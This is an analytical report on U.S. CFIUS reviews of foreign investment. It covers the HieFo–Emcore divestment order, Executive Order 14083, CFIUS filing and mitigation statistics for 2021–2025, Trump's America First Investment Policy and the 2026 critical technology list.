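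Indium phosphide is a semiconductor that efficiently emits and detects light at the wavelengths that travel best through optical fiber. Silicon, which ordinary processors are made of, emits light very poorly. Manufacturers therefore use indium phosphide for the lasers that turn electrical signals into light at one end of a fiber, and often for the detectors that turn the light back into electrical signals at the other. These chips carry data between machines, whereas AI processors like those Cerebras makes perform calculations.

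HieFo is registered as an American company, but the committee had jurisdiction because a Chinese citizen controls it, which makes it a "foreign person" under the law, as Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) explains. The purchase was covered even though HieFo bought assets rather than a company, because a factory with its contracts, inventory and intellectual property is a working business. The regulations exclude a purchase of software alone.

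CFIUS became involved after the sale had closed, according to EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*, so the parties had evidently not obtained clearance first. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects CFIUS to keep pursuing deals like this one that were not filed for review, including small asset sales and sales out of bankruptcy.

Trump signed the order on 2 January 2026, 20 months after the purchase. Its text, the White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, makes the two findings that the statute requires but names no specific risk. The Treasury separately gave the committee's reasons, which were that HieFo might get access to Emcore's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and that chips might be diverted from the United States.

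HieFo had 180 days, until 1 July 2026, to sell the business, and CFIUS could extend that deadline. Most of the other terms resemble those for Suirui, including weekly reports and a 30-day period in which CFIUS can object to a buyer. Suirui's staff, by contrast, had to stay away from Jupiter's technology immediately, while HieFo had to keep outsiders away from Emcore's but could let its own staff use it until the sale unless CFIUS imposed further conditions. Letting HieFo's staff keep their access was probably the only practical option, because HieFo was running the business itself, whereas Jupiter had its own staff.

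The passing of 1 July does not by itself show that HieFo sold the business or broke the order. CFIUS does not have to announce an extension, and it has up to 90 days after HieFo certifies a sale to check that it is complete. CFIUS is only required to confirm completion to HieFo, in writing. The public learned the details of Suirui's extensions mainly from the Justice Department's complaint.

Even a prompt sale would address one of the Treasury's concerns better than the other. A new owner can keep the chips available to American customers. But HieFo's engineers had worked with the process for 20 months before the order, and they would still know what they learned even if the company returned or destroyed its files.

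### The published reasons and Executive Order 14083

The Jupiter case best fits the cybersecurity factor in section 3(b) of Executive Order 14083, because the government's complaint describes nearly the same danger. The factor on third-party ties also fits well, because one of the committee's main concerns was that China Mobile held a stake in the buyer and could appoint a director. The supply chain factor fits only partly. Jupiter sold to the military, which section 2(a) tells officials to consider, but the government feared that the products might be compromised, not that Suirui would stop supplying them. The case hardly involves technological leadership, since the government did not suggest that China needed Jupiter's video processors to catch up.

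The Emcore case matches almost the opposite set of factors. Access to know-how falls under technological leadership, and the chips are plainly microelectronics. The supply chain factor covers harms such as the diversion of chips from American customers. The published reasons do not include cybersecurity and contain little about third-party ties. The only foreign connection in the presidential order is the citizenship of the person who controls HieFo. The committee may have had evidence of that person's links to others in China, but it has not published any.

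Neither presidential order cites Executive Order 14083. Both say Trump considered the factors in subsection (f) of Section 721 "as appropriate". The Justice Department's complaint does not cite Executive Order 14083 either, though it cites two older executive orders, from 1975 and 2008, when describing the committee's powers and membership.

Biden's order may still have played a part. It instructs the committee, while a President who blocks a deal needs only the findings in the statute. Citing a predecessor's instructions would add nothing to his authority and might give the buyer another point to dispute. If those instructions affected either case, they would have done so earlier, in the committee's confidential risk analysis. CFIUS first contacted Jupiter 18 months after Biden signed the order, and HieFo's purchase also came after the signing, so the committee was instructed to consider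 all five factors in both reviews.

The silence does show that the government did not need Executive Order 14083 to justify either decision in public. Section 721 already covered critical infrastructure, critical technologies and foreign control of domestic industries, which are broad enough to include everything the government said about Jupiter and Emcore. The Jupiter complaint closely matches section 3(b) of the order, but that is weak evidence that the order influenced the decision. A Chinese owner with access to equipment in military command centers would also have worried officials in 2021, before the order was issued, if they had known about the deal.

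## What the committee's figures and later policy show

Officials could have reached the same results in the Rain, Cerebras, Jupiter and Emcore cases without Executive Order 14083, so those cases do not show how much the order changed. The yearly figures CFIUS publishes on all its cases show reasonably well whether reviews became harder after September 2022, but they show much less clearly what happened to AI deals.

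### The dispute over the order's effect

Freshfields' *New CFIUS Executive Order Reflects Evolved CFIUS National Security Risk Analysis* (2022), published eight days after Biden signed the order, described it as more a reflection of current trends than a new direction, since CFIUS was already looking at supply chains, cybersecurity and commercial technology with no obvious military use. The firm still thought the order was worth issuing, because CFIUS had last published formal guidance in 2008 and a presidential instruction would align the agencies better. It also expected small changes, in that officials might ask about deals they would previously have left alone and might be slightly more likely to want conditions on deals in the sectors Biden had named.

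Biden's officials made a similar case. In *Biden officials say ‘CFIUS’ executive order focuses transaction reviews on cyber*, Mitchell (2022) quoted one as saying that the order neither expanded nor limited the committee's jurisdiction. Another called it the kind of public message to companies that the committee often cannot send through its daily work.

Others thought the order did more. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Mitchell that it "expands the purview" of reviews. Defense One's *White House Announces New Restrictions on Foreign Investment in US Tech* (2022) reported that more foreign investments would now require federal approval. That was wrong as a matter of law, because the order made no new filing mandatory.

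Much of this disagreement comes from confusing jurisdiction with scrutiny. The officials were right about jurisdiction, but the committee can examine the same deals more or less closely. The Congressional Research Service thinks the order may broaden the range of technologies and risks that officials consider when using the committee's existing authority.

Some critics say the factors are too broad, since most advanced businesses have some connection to supply chains, technological leadership or data. The law firm Freshfields warned that as economic considerations grow, the committee will catch more deals only remotely connected to national security. It also said the order does not create an economic benefit test, under which officials would ask whether a deal is good for the economy.

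The opposite complaint is that a better list of risks does nothing about deals the committee cannot review or never hears of. Swift and Soh (2026) make this argument about the whole review system in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*. They point to "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company starts a new American business instead of buying one. These generally escape review unless the real estate rules apply.

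They also describe buyers who use American shell companies to hide foreign control. In 2016 Canyon Bridge, a Delaware-registered fund with an office in Silicon Valley, offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor, using money that turned out to come from the Chinese government. The main difficulty is detecting such buyers, since the committee has jurisdiction over them even if they register in Delaware, as the HieFo case showed. An executive order cannot close the greenfield gap, because that gap is in the law itself.

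### Investigations before and after the order

The share of notices that move from the 45-day review to an investigation is a rough measure of scrutiny. The percentages below come from the counts in CFIUS's report on 2025.

| Year | Notices | Investigations | Share investigated | Declarations | CFIUS asked for a full notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 47.8% | 164 | 30 (18.3%) |
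| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 57.0% | 154 | 50 (32.5%) |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 54.9% | 109 | 20 (18.3%) |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 55.5% | 116 | 17 (14.7%) |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 55.1% | 140 | 36 (25.7%) |

The share of notices that went to investigation rose by nine percentage points in 2022 and has hardly changed since. The order was signed too late in the year to explain the rise. About 70 percent of the year had passed when it was signed on 15 September, and any notice accepted before August had already finished its first stage.

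Scrutiny probably increased before Biden signed the order, though a later increase is possible. If filings arrived evenly through 2022 and those from January to July went to investigation at the 2021 rate, about 70 percent of the later ones would have had to go to investigation to produce the year's total. The rate would then have had to fall to 55 percent in 2023, the first full year under the order. In *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Transactions Facing Longer Road to Approval*, written in August 2023, the law firm Covington also dated the heavier scrutiny to about 18 months earlier, which would be early 2022.

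The figures for declarations also show little evidence of a lasting effect. CFIUS asked for a full notice after almost a third of declarations in 2022, but the share returned to its 2021 level in 2023.

The investigation rates since the order look less remarkable beside older ones. CFIUS investigated 73 percent of notices in 2017 and 69 percent in 2018. The comparison is imperfect because, since 2020, parties to any covered transaction have been able to file a short declaration instead of a notice. If simple deals moved to declarations, the remaining notices would be harder cases, which would raise the share investigated in later years.

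The order may still have had an effect that these numbers don't measure. Without it, the share might have fallen back to 48 percent. The order might also have changed the questions officials asked without changing the number of investigations.

Refiling also distorts the counts. When time runs short, parties often withdraw a notice and file it again, and CFIUS counts both filings. In 2025 parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. Linklaters' *Slowing Down in More Ways than One* estimated that the number of distinct deals fell from 340 in 2021 to 321 in 2022, even though total filings rose from 436 to 440. CFIUS warns that various factors make year-to-year trends hard to extrapolate.

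### Why the figures cannot isolate AI deals

CFIUS sorts its cases by standard industry codes, and its tables have no category for AI. The closest categories are semiconductors and computing infrastructure, which includes data processing and web hosting. The committee received 16 semiconductor notices in 2023, 4 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. It received 1, 5 and 6 computing infrastructure notices in those years.

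Including declarations, there were 20 semiconductor filings in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Akin Gump's *CFIUS Reports Substantial Increase in Use of Mitigation Measures in 2022* counted 21 for 2022, apparently also including declarations. Apart from the drop in 2024, the number has barely changed. The order was in force from 2023 through 2025, so it can hardly explain both the drop and the recovery.

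The rise in computing infrastructure notices could mean that investors were filing more often out of caution, or that they were buying more data center businesses. The numbers are also small enough for one difficult case to noticeably change the count, since a deal that the parties refile twice counts as three notices.

AI companies are probably spread across many other categories. The parties usually supply their own industry code, and a model developer could reasonably call itself a software publisher, a computer systems designer or a research company. Notices for computer systems design rose from 11 in 2023 to 26 in 2024, while those for scientific research fell from 25 to 10. Some of these shifts may reflect how companies describe themselves. Each category also contains many businesses unrelated to AI.

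A proper test of the order's effect would compare AI deals from before and after September 2022, with similar investors and similar rights, and include what the committee decided and why. It would also have to account for other changes, such as the tightening of chip export controls over the same period. In its report on 2024, CFIUS described new rules that let it demand more information and set deadlines for answering its mitigation proposals, and Treasury raised the maximum penalty from $250,000 to $5 million. Even a complete record of cases would omit investors who decided not to bid after reading the order.

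### The America First Investment Policy

Trump set out his own approach in the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum dated 21 February. It did not revoke Biden's order and shares some of its themes. Unlike Biden's order, which names no country, the memorandum accuses China of systematically directing investment into American companies to obtain technology, often through funds in third countries. It directs the government to use CFIUS and other legal tools to restrict China-affiliated investment in technology, critical infrastructure, health care, agriculture, energy and other strategic sectors.

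In the memorandum, Trump cites AI as a reason both to welcome foreign investment and to restrict it. He wants an open investment environment so that companies build AI in the United States, and he mentions allies with "tremendous sovereign wealth funds". He also wants to keep foreign adversaries away from American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence", and to seek more authority over greenfield investments.

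Restrictions are to ease in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. This builds on the concern about third-party ties in Biden's order by offering investors looser restrictions as they cut those ties. The change matters most for Gulf investors such as G42, whose notice on Cerebras was still open when Trump issued the policy. Passive investments remain welcome from everyone, including Chinese investors, provided they bring no governance rights, influence over decisions or access to nonpublic technology.

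The memorandum also calls for an end to "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. More generally, it favors specific actions that a company can complete within a set time. Most of the recent fall in mitigation came before this policy. In August 2026 Covington put the share of notices with mitigation measures at 15 percent in both 2022 and 2023 and about 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) and Dechert both note that the 2024 drop preceded the policy.

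Published mitigation rates differ in which measures they include and whether they are a share of notices or of distinct deals. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 deals with mitigation agreements, or 7 percent of notices. Including two agreements for abandoned deals raises the figure to 8 percent, and including every kind of measure and condition raises it to 12 percent. White & Case's *CFIUS 2022 Annual Report Shows Significant Increase in Imposition of Mitigation Measures* reported a rate of nearly one in four for 2022, but as a share of distinct deals, which are fewer than notices.

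The overall mitigation rate, as measured by Covington, nearly halved in 2024, while Biden was still in office and his order was in force. Freshfields had expected slightly more mitigation in the sectors the order named, but the public figures do not show whether that happened.

Officials have more clearly eased their demands on sensitive data, an area the order had stressed. The Justice Department, which usually leads such cases, required mitigation in 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal 2025. According to Covington, that was less than half its average over the previous five years, on a similar number of cases. The department has become less insistent on mitigation when no party has close ties to China or another country of concern. It also now has a separate program restricting transfers of Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, so it may need CFIUS less.

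### Faster review for known investors

The memorandum promised a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries. CFIUS has been testing one, the Known Investor Program, since May 2025 with a sample of frequent filers from different countries. These investors complete a long questionnaire before they have a deal to file, so that officials already know who they are when they file one. The program does not change the committee's jurisdiction or the legal process.

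*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarizes the draft conditions for entry. An investor would need to have had about three deals cleared in the past three years, expect to file another within 12 months, and have a clean record with the committee. It could have only limited ties to adversary countries, such as an interest of no more than 10 percent and no right to appoint directors. The hypothetical Singapore fund, which gets a third of its money from Chinese partners, would presumably not qualify.

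The program's benefit is likely to be modest. Knowing an investor in advance helps officials assess the threat, but they must still assess the vulnerability and consequences in each deal. For a company that designs advanced AI chips, those two assessments may take most of the review time. Investors who commented on the program also asked whether the savings would justify the extra disclosure.

Covington called the results so far mixed and had not seen the trial make reviews more efficient or predictable for participants. The committee's figures also do not show that clearance became easier for investors from allied countries. French, German, Singaporean and South Korean investors together filed 24 more declarations in 2025 than the year before, but the total number of declarations that CFIUS cleared rose only from 91 to 92. Government shutdowns, which paused the committee's review clock for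 more than 120 days in total, are probably part of the reason clearances rose so little.

Swift and Soh's more basic objection is that the program collects information from investors who are willing to disclose it, while those most likely to pose a risk will stay out. Time saved on familiar investors could still go to harder cases, but the program will not uncover hidden owners.

### An allied buyer and the steel supply chain

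In January 2025 Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, even though Japan is a U.S. ally. That June the White House (2025) published an order in which Trump found that conditions could adequately mitigate the national security risk, and the purchase went ahead. Dechert reports that the conditions included a national security agreement and a perpetual "golden share", which gives the U.S. government a right of consent over certain company decisions. A permanent condition is somewhat at odds with Trump's stated preference for obligations that companies can complete.

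The case shows how the supply chain factor can count against a buyer with no obvious ties to an adversary, though it has no direct connection to AI. If the concern is whether the United States can rely on domestic production, the target's importance may matter more than the buyer's nationality. Covington describes a similar debate within CFIUS in 2026 over whether any foreign company should be allowed to buy the only qualified supplier of a part for an important weapons program. A small chip designer in that position could face a difficult review even if the buyer were Japanese or British.

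### The 2026 strategy and its technology list

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, also addresses technological leadership, the factor in Biden's order most relevant to AI. It directs CFIUS to consider whether the technology is available abroad, how feasible military and other security uses are, and how far a deal might improve American innovation, resilience or security in critical technologies. The strategy does not cite Executive Order 14083 and presents its plans for CFIUS as part of Trump's investment policy.

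The second consideration resembles the order's test of future advances. The other two are more favorable to investors. If a Chinese company can buy an equivalent chip design elsewhere, blocking one American sale achieves less. Funding for a new laboratory could also now count in a deal's favor. Biden's order says that foreign investment can foster innovation, but it does not direct the committee to weigh that benefit.

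This moves the review closer to the economic test that Freshfields said the order had avoided, although the strategy limits the test to critical technologies. CSIS warns that giving more weight to economic factors could politicize reviews. The risk seems real, because officials can dispute whether a deal helps innovation much more easily than whether a design is on a control list.

The strategy also includes a revised list of critical and emerging technologies. The list has 14 areas:

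- advanced manufacturing and materials;
- AI and autonomy;
- biotechnology;
- communications and networking;
- directed energy;
- future computing technologies;
- hypersonics and advanced missiles;
- information management and cybersecurity;
- nuclear energy;
- positioning, navigation and timing;
- quantum information technologies;
- semiconductors and microelectronics;
- sensing and signature management;
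- space technologies.

A second table in the strategy lists the same 14. An earlier passage on military advantage lists only 12, leaving out biotechnology and quantum technology, which may explain why counts differ.

Biden's order names six areas as fundamental to technological leadership. Four of them (microelectronics, AI, biotechnology and quantum computing) are on the new list. The fifth, climate adaptation, is missing. The sixth is clean energy, and nuclear power is the only form of it with its own area on the new list, whereas the order gives battery storage and hydrogen as examples. Section 2(b)(iv) of the order requires the published list to include all six areas, so if the White House means the new list to meet that requirement, the list is incomplete. CFIUS must still consider the missing areas as appropriate, because the order itself names them.

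The list describes AI in much more detail than the order, which does not define the term. Its 12 AI subfields include foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), robotics, systems of several AI agents, and methods for interpreting and controlling AI. Specialized AI hardware is listed under semiconductors, and brain-inspired computing, Rain AI's field, is listed under future computing. Because these subfields are only examples, they help an official decide what to look at but would make a poor legal boundary.

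CFIUS also has more people who can use such a list. In 2025 the Treasury created an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. The law firm HSF Kramer expects the office to bring closer technical questioning of deals in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. If that happens, the new staff may be as much the cause as either president's instructions.

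### Proposals to Congress

The Trump administration says in the strategy that it will seek, in consultation with Congress, to expand the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies and to monitor greenfield investments that pose especially high risks. It does not say which technologies it would add. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider using the White House list when deciding which small stakes the committee can review.

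For AI, this would be a much larger legal change than Biden's order. A foreign fund that took a board observer seat at a developer of foundation models would fall under the committee's jurisdiction even if no export control covered the models and the company held little personal data. But the fund would not necessarily have to file unless Congress or the Treasury also changed the filing rule, which depends on export controls.

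The drawback would be uncertainty about which businesses are covered. A company can usually find out whether a chip is on an export control list, but it would be much harder to tell whether a business that adapts someone else's model for accountants develops "foundation models". Cautious lawyers would probably file when in doubt, which would give the committee more routine cases when, according to Covington, it has fewer experienced staff.

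The Congressional Research Service raises other options for Congress. Congress could add the factors in Biden's order to the statute's list, which it last updated in 2007, so that a later president could not remove them by executive order alone. It could require CFIUS to report on investments from countries of concern by sector, supply chain and company, which would make the cumulative factor easier for outsiders to check. It could also decide when a series of investments should trigger a new review.
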